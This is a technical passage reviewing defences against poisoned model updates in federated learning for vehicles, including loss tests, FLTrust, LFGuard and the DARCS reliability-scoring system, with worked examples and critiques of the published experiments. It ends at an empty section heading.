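Rules that compare updates with one another lose their guarantee once half the group is malicious, which will eventually happen at a roadside unit serving five vehicles. If the unit holds a trusted dataset, such as a few hundred correctly labelled photographs of road surfaces, it can test each vehicle's model directly. The result depends on which roads the photographs show, but not on how many other vehicles are malicious.

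### Paying vehicles for suitable images

One of the first selection schemes for vehicles did no testing and assumed no attackers. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning in Vehicular Edge Computing*, dealt with moving cars that take blurred pictures and slow computers that hold up the round. The server cannot look at the pictures, so it estimates the blur from the car's speed. For a camera facing sideways and a stationary object, the blur in pixels is

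$$L = \frac{v\,s\,H}{\sigma\,Q},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $s$ the focal length, $H$ the exposure time, $\sigma$ the distance to the object and $Q$ the width of a pixel. With the camera in the simulation and an object 5 metres away, this comes to about $0.91v$, so a car at 10 metres per second smears the object over nine pixels.

The scheme does not simply prefer sharp images. Classification works best when the training images are about as blurred as the images the model will later see, so Ye and colleagues score quality by closeness to the blur $L_t$ of the test images:

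$$\beta = \begin{cases} e^{0.5(L-L_t)} & L \le L_t \\ e^{-0.8(L-L_t)} & L > L_t. \end{cases}$$

With $L_t = 3$, an image with three pixels of blur scores 1, a perfectly sharp image scores 0.22, and an image with six pixels of blur scores 0.09. The parameter $e$ reflects computing power and is low for vehicles that can process images with little effort. The ratio $\theta = \beta/e$ is the vehicle's type, and a vehicle with a high type is a good participant.

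Each vehicle knows its own type. The server knows only how many vehicles of each type there are, from past records, so it uses contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how an employer can deal with workers whose abilities are hidden. It publishes a menu in which each item states a number of images, an amount of computing and a payment $p$. If $c_n$ is the cost of fulfilling item $n$ (after dividing out $e$), the menu has to satisfy

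$$\theta_n p_n - c_n \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_n p_n - c_n \ge \theta_n p_j - c_j \ \text{ for every other item } j.$$

Under the first condition, no vehicle loses by taking part, and under the second, each does best with the item meant for its type. For example, there might be two types, $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, and two jobs, a small one that costs 2 and a large one that costs 6. The server pays 2 for the small job and 4 for the large one, and a vehicle's gain is $\theta$ times the payment, minus the cost. The low type breaks even on the small job and would lose 2 on the large one, so it has no reason to pose as the high type. The high type gains 2 either way, and a slightly higher payment for the large job would make it prefer that job.

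This works only because the model multiplies the payment by image quality, which implies that owners of blurrier cameras care less about money. Ye and colleagues then give all vehicles the same computing cost to make the problem solvable, so vehicle types differ only in image quality. If owners value payment equally regardless of image quality, every vehicle has the same type and the menu of contracts cannot separate them. An attacker who wants to damage the trained model can also take the best-paid contract at a loss.

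The experiments used ten simulated vehicles, with training images artificially blurred by 1 to 10 pixels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the contracts raised accuracy over federated averaging by 6.28% when the test images were sharp and by 2.42% when they were blurred. On Belgian traffic signs the gains were 0.2% (about five of the 2,534 test signs) and 1.23%. The clearer benefit was timing, because the contracts made vehicles finish together, while the length of a round under federated averaging varied with the computers taking part.

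### A learned selection policy and a loss test

Zhang and colleagues replaced the contracts with reinforcement learning in their 2024 scheme for asynchronous training, and added a trusted dataset for dealing with attackers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that pay best. Here the program runs at the roadside unit and decides which of $K$ vehicles take part. In each time slot $t$ it receives the state

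$$s(t) = \big(R(t),\ \mu(t),\ d(t),\ a(t-1)\big),$$

which contains every vehicle's transmission rate, available computing power and position along the road, plus the previous action. The action gives each vehicle a number $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1, and vehicles with at least 0.5 are selected. The reward is

$$r(t) = -\frac{K}{\sum_n \lambda_n}\left[W_1\,\text{Loss}(t) + W_2\,\bar T(t)\right],$$

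where $\text{Loss}(t)$ is the average loss of the selected vehicles' models, $\bar T(t)$ their average training and upload time, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ set the balance between them. The fraction in front discourages the policy from relying on very few vehicles. With five vehicles it is 1.25 if the $\lambda_n$ add up to 4, and 5 if they add up to 1.

The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses two neural networks. One outputs the action, and the other estimates the long-run reward. Training uses this estimate to improve the first network, which is the only one needed afterwards.

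The state includes neither the amount of data at each vehicle nor the noise in its model. The amount of data affects the reward only through training time and loss. The policy can therefore learn that the vehicle in fifth position tends to raise the loss, but nothing in the state shows that a new vehicle with a fast computer has a broken camera.

Selected vehicles train and upload in their own time. To reduce the influence of stale models, each vehicle computes two delay weights from its training time $T_l$ and upload time $T_u$,

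$$\beta_1 = 0.9^{\,T_l-0.5}, \qquad \beta_2 = 0.9^{\,T_u-0.5},$$

and the roadside unit mixes the result into the shared model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \beta\, w_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\beta_1\beta_2\, w_k.$$

A delay of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and a delay of 1.5 gives 0.9. There is a problem with multiplying the model itself by these weights. Suppose a parameter equals 10 in both the shared model and the vehicle's model, both delays are 1.5 and $\beta = 0.5$. The new value is $5 + 0.5 \times 0.81 \times 10 = 9.05$, although the two models agreed on 10. Using the weights to set the mixing proportion instead,

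$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\beta_1\beta_2\,(w_k - w_{\text{old}}),$$

would leave the parameter at 10 and still give a late model less influence.

The defence against poisoning is a single comparison. The roadside unit trains a model of its own on its trusted dataset and records the loss $L_{\text{RSU}}$. It accepts vehicle $k$ only if

$$L_k \le 1.25\, L_{\text{RSU}}.$$

If the roadside unit's loss is 0.40, the limit is 0.50. The check doesn't require comparing an update with those from other vehicles, so it suits updates that arrive one at a time.

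Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, using MNIST digits rather than road images and five vehicles at one roadside unit. In the selection test, the loss fell steadily under the learned policy but fluctuated sharply under ordinary synchronous and asynchronous training. Both ordinary methods kept including the one vehicle that had little data, a slow computer and a noisy model. Ignoring either training time or upload time made the result a little worse.

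In the poisoning test, attackers tampered with two of the vehicles that the policy had already selected. One attack changed every label $y$ to $9-y$, so that a 2 became a 7, and the other inverted the images, turning each pixel value $a$ into $1-a$. Changing the labels did more harm than inverting the images. The loss check improved accuracy under both attacks, though Zhang and colleagues concede that the gain was not very obvious with so few attacked vehicles. When they raised the share of attacked vehicles, the error rate rose quickly without the check but barely changed with it.

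The roadside unit's clean data came from an extra simulated vehicle and matched an honest vehicle's data in size and type. These conditions were favourable, because a real roadside unit would probably have less data, from a narrower range of roads.

### The vehicle reports its own loss

A more basic weakness of the published algorithm is that the roadside unit computes $L_{\text{RSU}}$ but never runs the vehicle's model. The vehicle computes $L_k$ on its own data after training and uploads the value with its model. If the limit is 0.50, a malicious vehicle can report 0.30 and send any parameters. The simulated attackers tampered with data but reported $L_k$ truthfully, as a vehicle might if its labels were corrupted without its owner's knowledge. The good results therefore apply to that case and not to an attacker who controls the software.

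False loss reports would also mislead the selection policy, because its reward includes the average reported loss. Each vehicle also reports its own delays and applies its own delay weights, so it can pass off a stale model as fresh.

Even a truthfully reported loss can fail to reveal flipped labels. Changing every $y$ to $9-y$ only renames the digits, and a model starting from random parameters can learn the new names just as easily. In the first round, an attacked vehicle should therefore have about the same loss as an honest one. The attack raises the loss only later, once the shared model has learned the correct labels and the vehicle has to unlearn them. Longer local training helps the attacker because it gives the model time to fit the false labels.

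To fix this, the roadside unit should run each received model on its clean images and compute the loss itself. The vehicle should send its model unscaled, and the roadside unit should apply the delay weight using arrival times from its own clock. It also has to split the trusted dataset, because a reference model trained on the test images would have an unfair advantage and make honest vehicles look worse than they are. The factor of 1.25 would have to be chosen again, because it would apply to a different quantity.

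This test takes time and requires labelled images. With 200 test images and five vehicles, the roadside unit makes 1,000 predictions per round. At 10 milliseconds each, these take 10 seconds, a fifth of the 50 seconds a car may spend in range, although a graphics processor handling images in batches could be much faster. Getting an accurate result is harder. If the 200 images are divided equally among ten classes, each class has 20, and a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The roadside unit would detect a model that has stopped recognising ice altogether, but could easily miss one whose recall for ice has fallen by 10 points.

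One could keep the vehicles' own reports and make them harder to misuse. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, ask each client how many examples it has of each class and how many of these the current shared model classifies correctly. For ten classes the report takes 84 bytes. The server pools the counts to estimate the accuracy $\hat A_k$ for each class $k$, then computes

$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\,\hat A_k,$$

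where $a_j$ is client $j$'s reported accuracy and $\pi_{jk}$ the share of its examples in class $k$. Suppose the shared model is right on 90% of dry roads and 50% of icy ones. A vehicle with 80% icy images should report about 58%, so a report of 57% is unremarkable. From a vehicle with 80% dry images, the expected figure is 82%, and 57% would be suspicious.

In a test with 20 clients, no attackers and severely uneven data, this correction reduced the number of honest clients the server excluded from an average of 18.3 to none. Without it, accuracy fell to 16.3%. Attackers can still lie by evaluating the model on the original labels and training on the flipped ones, so Rahman and colleagues also check whether the change in each client's final layer points the same way as the median change. With moderately uneven data and 40% of clients malicious, the combined method caught every lying client,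 but detection was limited when the data were severely uneven.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust, which withstood the XFED attack when the majority rules did not, uses clean data to judge directions. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on about 100 clean examples, just as a client would, to obtain its own update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ receives a trust score

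$$TS_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big).$$

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i TS_i} \sum_i TS_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i.$$

Suppose the server's own update is (4, 3) and four vehicles send the following:

| Vehicle's update | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | (3, 4) |
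| (12, 16) | 0.96 | (3, 4) |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | excluded |
| (4, −3) | 0.28 | (4, −3) |

The result is about (3.1, 3.1). Rescaling removes the advantage of the oversized update, and the reversed update has no effect. The last vehicle, which might have driven on ice, gets 13% of the weight, but would have got none if the server's update had been (3, 4).

Cao and colleagues usually tested 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without an attack and up to 90% under attack, while FLTrust had 18 to 20% under every attack they tried. When handwritten digits were divided unevenly among clients, FLTrust resisted standard attacks even with 90% of clients malicious. Attackers who knew the rule and all the updates had to control more than 40 to 60% of clients to defeat it, depending on the dataset. The clean examples alone could not have produced these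 models, since training only on them gave a 21% error rate on digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

The final error also provably stays bounded for any number of malicious clients, provided that the loss is strongly convex, which means it has a single lowest point, and that the clients' data and the clean examples come from the same source. Neither assumption holds for a fleet training a neural network, because the network's loss is not strongly convex and vehicles on different roads collect different data.

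FLTrust needs a change to work in asynchronous training. Its formula divides by the sum of the trust scores, so an update that arrives alone gets full weight even with a score of 0.01. The roadside unit would have to use the score itself as the mixing proportion.

To find out what happens when the clean data are unrepresentative, Cao and colleagues took an increasing share of the 100 examples from one class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

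| Share from one class | No attack | Label flipping | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 24% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Some imbalance in the clean data did little harm. When one class made up 80% of the data, the other nine had about two examples each, and the model failed completely even without an attacker. A roadside unit whose clean photographs nearly all show dry asphalt could cause the same failure even if every vehicle is honest.

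Later tests were less favourable to FLTrust. Rahman and colleagues ran it with 20 clients, eight of which flipped all their labels. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, it reached 69.2% accuracy, the best of the six existing methods they compared, while their own method reached 72.0%. But FLTrust gave zero weight to 44% of the honest clients in the final round. On evenly divided data it gave zero weight to 50%, so unusual data cannot be the whole explanation. Late in training, honest updates may consist largely of noise, in which case their cosine similarity to the server's update is about as likely to be negative as positive.

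When the data were severely uneven, FLTrust reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for plain averaging with no defence. The standard version of FLTrust rescales the running statistics that some network layers keep about their inputs, and this sometimes produced invalid losses. Leaving those statistics unscaled prevented the invalid losses but lowered accuracy on the moderately uneven data to 57.8%.

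### Effects on the loss and patterns in the output

A roadside unit can also ask what an update does to the shared model. Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed such a test in 2020. The server combines the updates with and without update $i$, evaluates both models on clean data and computes

$$I_i = L(\text{with } i) - L(\text{without } i).$$

It then rejects the updates with the largest $I_i$. If the loss is 0.42 with all five vehicles' updates and 0.35 without the third, the third update raises the loss by 0.07 and is the obvious candidate for rejection. In asynchronous training, the roadside unit could compare the shared model's loss just before and just after mixing in each vehicle's model.

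The server has to decide how many updates to reject, which raises the same difficulty as setting the trimmed mean. According to Cao and colleagues, the original tests already showed that rejection was ineffective in many cases. Small effects can add up over many rounds, and a backdoor may not change the loss on clean images. The FLStealth attack on driving models is designed to do damage with updates that look benign to such tests.

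Accuracy averaged over all test images is especially poor at revealing label flipping. If 5% of the images show ice and a poisoned model gets half of them wrong, overall accuracy drops by only 2.5 percentage points. *Federated Learning based on Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks in IoT* (2022) therefore evaluates each client's model separately for every class. With a trusted test set, this method defended successfully in 100% of cases, compared with 40 to 85% for a companion method that only measured how similar the clients' models were. However, splitting the results by class worsens the shortage of test images, as the 9-point standard error above shows.

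*DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes LFGuard, a defence for vehicular networks. LFGuard feeds the output-layer activations of each vehicle's model into a multi-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between groups of points. The activations are the numbers the model uses to make its final choice. For a photograph of a stop sign, an honest model might give 0.8 to "stop" and 0.1 to "speed limit", while a poisoned one might give 0.3 and 0.6. The classifier uses the pattern of such differences across many images to label the whole model as honest or malicious.

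The output neurons are worth checking because *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) found that honest and malicious clients push those of the source and target classes in opposite directions. Ben Chaabene's thesis, *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a multi-class support vector machine after anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction. In those experiments, a single malicious client cut source recall by more than 25%.

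Besides clean images, LFGuard needs a support vector machine trained on examples of honest and poisoned models, and it may not recognise an attack unlike those examples. Its evaluation used traffic signs, which look much the same everywhere, whereas a wet road in a city may look very different from one in a forest. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025) argues that signals taken from a whole model or a whole output layer cannot reliably detect poisoned road-condition models. Liu and Papadimitratos add that LFGuard never permanently excludes a vehicle, so an attacker it catches can try again in the next round.

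### Where clean data come from, and the roads they lack

Cao and colleagues consider 100 examples few enough to label by hand, and cite Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to create clean data. A road authority could similarly collect data with its own survey cars. A camera fixed to the roadside unit would be more convenient, but it points down at one stretch of road, while a car's camera points ahead from windscreen height. Testing a model on the roadside pictures may therefore not show much about how it works in a car. Clean data taken from vehicles' uploads or the internet would need checking, since FLTrust may not be robust if those data are poisoned.

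Each roadside unit could have a local dataset, which would match the roads nearby but not those that visiting vehicles have come from. For 500 roadside units with 100 images each, someone would have to label 50,000 images and replace many when the seasons change. A shared dataset needs less labelling and covers more conditions, but has fewer examples of each. If 2% of a fleet's images show ice, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none and a 68% chance of containing two or fewer. Choosing equal numbers from each known condition would be better than sampling at random.

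An honest vehicle from an icy mountain road can fail all of these tests if the clean images show only dry asphalt. In the published version of the loss test, its own loss on ice might be 0.60, above the limit of 0.50. It can fail the repaired version if its model became slightly worse on dry roads while learning about ice, because the roadside unit measures the loss only on dry roads. FLTrust may give it a score of zero because its update points in a direction that is not needed for dry roads. After the rejection, the shared model still performs badly on ice, so the same vehicle is likely to fail again.

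These exclusions can build up. In Rahman and colleagues' run with unadjusted accuracy reports, the server removed honest clients round after round until few were left. Their correction for class proportions helps when the unusual data belong to a class that several clients share. It helps less when every vehicle has images of the class "wet" but one vehicle's were all taken at night, because the expected accuracy comes mostly from daytime images.

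A roadside unit could judge a model separately on each condition and accept it if it improves on one without doing much harm to the others. It could also consider the vehicle's record, as HaghighiFard and Coleri do by including past accuracy in their reliability score. For a condition absent from the trusted dataset, the test gives no evidence either way. The roadside unit might hold the update until a survey car returns with labelled pictures of the same road, but by then the model would be stale and the vehicle that sent it would have left.

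## Scoring vehicles at cluster heads: the DARCS system

A cluster head that stays with the same vehicles for many rounds can judge each one by its record as well as its latest update. HaghighiFard and Coleri base their defence on such records. Their 2024 version blocks vehicles whose updates change direction sharply. Its 2025 successor, DARCS (Dynamic Anomaly Detection and Reliability-based Client Selection), adds a test on the length of updates, thresholds that adapt to each vehicle, weighting by reliability and a comparison between clusters. DARCS did well in simulation, but several of its tests, as published, seem unlikely to have produced those results.

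### How vehicles choose a cluster head

HaghighiFard and Coleri (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning in Multi-hop Cluster-Based VANETs*, proposed the clustering method behind both versions. A vehicle without a cluster asks the cluster heads in range for their models and calculates a cost for each,

$$\alpha\,|v_h - v_k| + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(\theta_h,\theta_k)\big),$$

where $v_h$ and $v_k$ are the speeds of the head and the vehicle, and $\theta_h$ and $\theta_k$ their model parameters. It joins the head with the lowest cost. If no head accepts it, it tries to connect through a member of a nearby cluster, and if that fails too, it may become a cluster head itself. The vehicles still looking for a cluster then compare two numbers, weighted in the same way: a vehicle's average difference in speed from its neighbours and how far its own model has turned since the previous round. The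 vehicle with the lowest total becomes the head.

Training converged fastest with $\alpha = 0.9$ in simulations of 10 and 20 vehicles. If speeds are in metres per second, a difference of 1 m/s then adds 0.9 to the cost, while two completely opposed models add only 0.2. Clusters therefore form almost entirely by speed, and vehicles with very different data can end up in the same cluster.

Each vehicle calculates and broadcasts its own two election numbers, so a malicious vehicle can report a perfectly steady model, become the cluster head, and then give its accomplices high scores or alter the average it passes on.

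### The 2024 version

*Secure Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks Using Dynamic Client Selection* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2024) uses one test for anomalies. The cluster head compares each vehicle's gradient with the one that vehicle sent in the previous round. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, meaning the direction has turned by more than 60 degrees, the cluster head blocks the vehicle for five rounds. The central server does the same with the models it receives from cluster heads.

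How well this works against added noise depends on the mean of the noise. Suppose the noise has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every parameter and is much larger than the honest gradient. Two successive noisy gradients then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $m=0$ this value is zero, and the cluster head blocks the vehicle. With $m=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.3$ it is 0.93, because the noise pushes every parameter the same way in every round. The cluster head would notice the attack when it starts, but could miss it afterwards if it compares one noisy gradient with another.

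Honest vehicles can fail the same test. If each gradient a vehicle computes is the true gradient $g$ plus an independent sampling error of typical length $s$, two successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about $\|g\|^2/(\|g\|^2+s^2)$. This drops below 0.5 once the error is longer than the true gradient, which becomes more likely late in training as $g$ shrinks.

The simulation had 25 vehicles with a 100-metre radio range in one square kilometre. They learned to recognise MNIST digits from uneven data, and 20% of them added noise, either in round 10 only or in every round from the tenth. HaghighiFard and Coleri averaged the convergence times over nine noise settings and two convergence thresholds:

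| Attack | With the 2024 defence | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Round 10 only | 33.1 rounds | 26.3 rounds |
| Every round from the tenth | 38.5 rounds | 24.4 rounds |

Training counts as converged when accuracy changes by less than the threshold over three successive rounds. This shows when the model settles but not how good it is. Convergence times also vary a lot by chance. At the stricter threshold, the attack-free runs listed beside the round-10 attacks took from 24 to 61 rounds, even though the noise settings cannot affect a run without an attack.

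Under continuous attack, the average delay was about 10 rounds for noise with mean 0 or 1 and 22 rounds for noise with mean 2. The longer delay fits the calculation above, but noise with mean 1 should also have passed the test, yet it did no more harm than noise with mean 0. The size of the noise may explain the longer delay better.

Clustering itself seems to have helped a great deal. Under continuous attack, the system converged in all 18 settings with clusters, while the same screening without clusters failed to converge in six of them.

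HaghighiFard and Coleri also compared their system with CosDefense, which Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) proposed in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*. CosDefense measures the cosine similarity between the last layer of each update and the last layer of the current shared model. It treats high similarity as suspicious because honest updates tend to move the model in new directions, whereas the attackers in their experiments sent updates aligned with the existing parameters, which held the model still. The server drops every client whose absolute similarity is at or above the average. With 30% of clients malicious, CosDefense finished with 83.4% accuracy on MNIST, while Krum finished with 9.8%.

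This rule drops at least one vehicle in every round, because the highest score can never be below the average. If five honest vehicles have similarities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the average is 0.03 and the rule drops the last two. In the 2024 comparison, CosDefense failed to converge in eight of the 18 settings with continuous attack, but it also ran without clusters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screening method.

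### The reliability score

Both versions give vehicle $k$ a score after round $i$,

$$R_k = w_A H_k + w_F F_k - w_N N_k.$$

$H_k$ is the vehicle's accuracy on a validation dataset, summed over all rounds and divided by $i$. $F_k$ is the share of rounds in which the cluster head accepted the vehicle's update, and $N_k$ is the share in which it flagged the update as anomalous. The experiments weight the three parts equally. Every cluster head needs a trusted dataset to measure accuracy.

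The following scores are for five imaginary vehicles after 50 rounds, with each weight equal to one third. The honest vehicles are 90% accurate whenever they contribute.

| Vehicle | $H$ | $F$ | $N$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, present in every round | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Malicious, 60% accurate, never flagged | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Honest, weak link, gets through in 40% of rounds | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
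| Honest, joined ten rounds ago | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Malicious, flagged whenever it returns from a block | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The vehicle that the cluster head repeatedly catches has the lowest score, mainly because it has rarely contributed. Its anomaly record lowers the score by only 0.06. The undetected attacker ranks well above two honest vehicles because dividing by all 50 rounds counts every absence as a round with zero accuracy.

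A long record also protects a vehicle that turns malicious. If a vehicle has been 95% accurate for 49 rounds and then sends a model with 10% accuracy, its historical accuracy falls only to 93.3%. DARCS has no rule for rejecting an update because of low accuracy in the current round, so the bad model keeps nearly its full weight.

*Hierarchical Multi-Task Federated Learning in VANETs* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2026) changes the score for a system in which vehicles learn different tasks. The new score leaves out the anomaly record and averages a vehicle's accuracy over the rounds in which it took part, which is fairer to newcomers. Vehicles don't share the final layers of their models, so each one measures its own accuracy on public validation data and reports the result. A malicious vehicle could report 100% regardless of its real accuracy. The paper leaves aggregation under attack to future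 work.

### One round at the cluster head

In DARCS, a round at the cluster head goes as follows:

1. The cluster head skips any vehicle that has not yet sat out a five-round block. It ranks the others by reliability score and keeps the top 75%.
2. It measures the length of each gradient and converts it into a Z-score, the distance from the mean length in standard deviations: $z_k = (\|g_k\| - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. If $z_k$ is 3 or more, or −3 or less, it discards the update, blocks the vehicle for five rounds and adds one to its count of anomalies.
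3. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining gradient and the plain average of those gradients. If a vehicle's similarity has changed by more than a threshold $\tau_k$ since the previous round, the cluster head replaces the vehicle's parameters with those stored from that round. The threshold starts at 0.90.
4. It tests each accepted model on the validation data and recalculates the vehicle's score. If historical accuracy is at least 95%, it lowers $\tau_k$ by 0.05, down to a minimum of 0.2.
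5. It averages the accepted gradients, weighted by reliability, $G = \sum_k R_k g_k / \sum_k R_k$, takes a training step with the result and sends the new model to the central server.

The shrinking threshold lets the cluster head hold good vehicles to a stricter standard, since they may become careless. The published settings make this hard to trigger, though, because the shared model levels off at about 95% accuracy and historical accuracy includes the poor early rounds. A vehicle would have to do better than the shared model for some time to bring its average up to 95%.

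### One round at the central server

The central server runs similar tests on the cluster heads. It computes a Z-score from the distance between each cluster's model and the global model, and blocks any cluster head whose score reaches 3. It also checks whether the direction of a cluster's changes has shifted sharply between rounds. In the final average, the server weights each cluster head that passes by its own reliability score.

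The server then compares the clusters with one another, since several compromised cluster heads might push the model the same way. If $\Delta_p$ is the change that cluster $p$ proposes to the previous global model, its consistency among $C$ clusters is

$$\bar c_p = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{q\neq p}\cos(\Delta_p,\Delta_q).$$

The server blocks a cluster head for five rounds if this average is below 0.9.

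That threshold is very strict. Suppose all honest clusters agree perfectly and one malicious cluster sends exactly the opposite update. Each honest cluster has a similarity of 1 to the $C-2$ other honest clusters and −1 to the malicious one, so its average is

$$\frac{(C-2)-1}{C-1} = \frac{C-3}{C-1}.$$

This is below 0.9 whenever there are 20 clusters or fewer. With ten clusters it is 0.78, so the server would block all ten. With ten or fewer, even a malicious update at right angles to the others would bring the honest clusters below the limit. Uneven data would lower the averages further.

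The server could avoid this by comparing each cluster's average with those of the other clusters, or by using the median similarity. HaghighiFard and Coleri mention deviations from the mean similarity across clusters when discussing their results, so the simulation may have used a relative comparison. Even then, the honest clusters would need to outnumber the coordinated malicious ones.

### Why a Z-score of 3 is hard to reach

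The limit on Z-scores in small groups, mentioned earlier, has a short proof. Let $d$ be the difference between one vehicle's update length and the mean of all $n$ lengths. Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the other $n-1$ differences add up to $-d$. Their squares are smallest in total when they are all equal, and then add up to $d^2/(n-1)$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation,

$$n\sigma^2 \ge d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|d|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{n-1}.$$

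In a cluster of five, no vehicle can score more than 2, however long its update is. In a cluster of nine, the limit is 2.83. In a cluster of ten, a vehicle can score exactly 3, but only if the other nine updates have the same length. Some software divides by $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation, in which case a score of 3 requires at least eleven vehicles.

Many of the simulated clusters must have been smaller than that. If 25 vehicles are spread evenly over a square kilometre, each has on average fewer than one other vehicle within 100 metres. Roads bring vehicles closer together, but HaghighiFard and Coleri describe the result of single-hop communication as "many small clusters".

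Larger clusters have a different problem when several vehicles attack at once. Suppose a share $p$ of the vehicles send updates that are all longer than the honest ones by the same amount $D$, and the honest lengths are equal. The mean is then $pD$ above the honest length, and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each malicious vehicle scores

$$z = \frac{(1-p)D}{D\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

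For $p=0.2$, the share of attackers in the simulations, this limit is exactly 2. A larger cluster or longer malicious updates cannot raise it, and variation among the honest lengths lowers it. A threshold of 3 works only if attackers make up at most 10% of the group. One attacker can exceed the limit by sending a much longer update than the others.

The simulated attackers were close to this worst case. They added noise with mean 2 and variance 0.3 to every parameter. In a simple digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, such noise has a length of about 184, which typically varies by only 0.3% from one attacker to the next.

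This probably explains why Z-score screening did so badly on its own. It lost 12 percentage points of accuracy under noise and 15 under gradient ascent, which reverses an update without changing its length. It never converged in 38 of 54 combinations of fleet, range, attack, convergence threshold and number of hops. It failed to converge equally often with one hop and three at a 100-metre range, although three hops produce larger clusters. It failed somewhat less often at a 500-metre range.

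HaghighiFard and Coleri took this benchmark from *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via User Elimination* (Galanis, 2024), but the original method was quite different. Galanis applied Z-scores to the training losses that clients report, with 50 or 100 clients in each round and a threshold of 1. On MNIST, this detected most label-flipping clients when up to 30% of clients were malicious, but fewer than 40% of them when the malicious share was higher. By the formula above, equal outliers score 1.53 when they are 30% of the group and 1.22 when they are 40%, so ordinary variation among honest losses can easily bring them below 1. The lower threshold also excludes more honest clients, because if losses are normally distributed, about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean even without an attack.

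### A direction test that measures change

DARCS compares directions mainly to detect gradient ascent. An honest gradient might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the average, while a reversed one has −0.9. But the pseudocode only tests how much this number has changed since the previous round:

| Vehicle | Previous cosine | Current cosine | Change | Result at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
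| Honest, on similar roads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | accepted |
| Malicious since the first round | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | accepted |
| Malicious from this round on | 0.90 | −0.90 | 1.80 | reset |
| Honest, has just reached an icy road | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | reset |

An attacker who reverses every gradient from the first round can pass indefinitely, and the attackers in the DARCS simulations did this. A vehicle that switches to gradient ascent later would fail once, but it could pass in the next round if the cluster head compares the new similarity with the one it has just recorded.

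Large noise causes another difficulty because the cluster head compares each gradient with a plain average. Suppose four vehicles send honest gradients of length 1 and a fifth sends noise of length 184. The average is then almost entirely noise, so the malicious gradient has a similarity of nearly 1 to it and the honest gradients have similarities close to 0. The Z-score test is meant to remove such a gradient first, but it cannot do so in a cluster of five.

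A cluster head could instead reject any gradient whose similarity to the coordinate-wise median is below zero. This would catch a reversed update in every round as long as most of the cluster is honest. It would also reject gradients from some honest vehicles with unusual data.

The direction test does not seem to affect a vehicle's anomaly record either. HaghighiFard and Coleri define the record as covering both tests, but in their pseudocode the cluster head adds to it only after a failed Z-score test.

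### What the 2025 simulations found

The main experiments again used MNIST, with 25 or 50 vehicles, 20% of them malicious. HaghighiFard and Coleri tested attacks that used added noise, gradient ascent or both, and this time ran CosDefense with clusters. They also removed two parts of DARCS, one at a time. The table shows approximately how many percentage points accuracy fell from the 95% reached without an attack, for 25 vehicles with a 100-metre range and one hop.

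| Defence | Noise | Gradient ascent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score alone | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| CosDefense | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| DARCS without adaptive thresholds | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DARCS without the cross-cluster check | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Full DARCS | 1–3 | 2 | 3 |

The full DARCS system kept accuracy within about 3 percentage points of the attack-free level. Without adaptive thresholds, accuracy fell as low as 75% in some rounds under noise, and without the cross-cluster check it fell to 80%.

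The range of 1 to 3 points for noise comes from two experiments that should have been identical. Full DARCS lost about 1 point in the test of adaptive thresholds and about 3 in the test of the cross-cluster check. Each component improved accuracy by 3 or 4 points, which is not much more than the difference of about 2 points between those results. The gains appeared under all three attacks, so they are probably real, but measuring them would require repeated runs.

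DARCS also converged at close to normal speed. Under noise, it took 63 rounds at the loosest threshold, compared with 61 without an attack, 72 for CosDefense and 76 for Z-scores alone. The 17% reduction in convergence time that the paper highlights is the difference between 63 and 76 rounds. The abstract reports this reduction for the combined attack, but Z-scores alone did not converge under that attack in the same setting.

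### How much comes from dropping the lowest quarter

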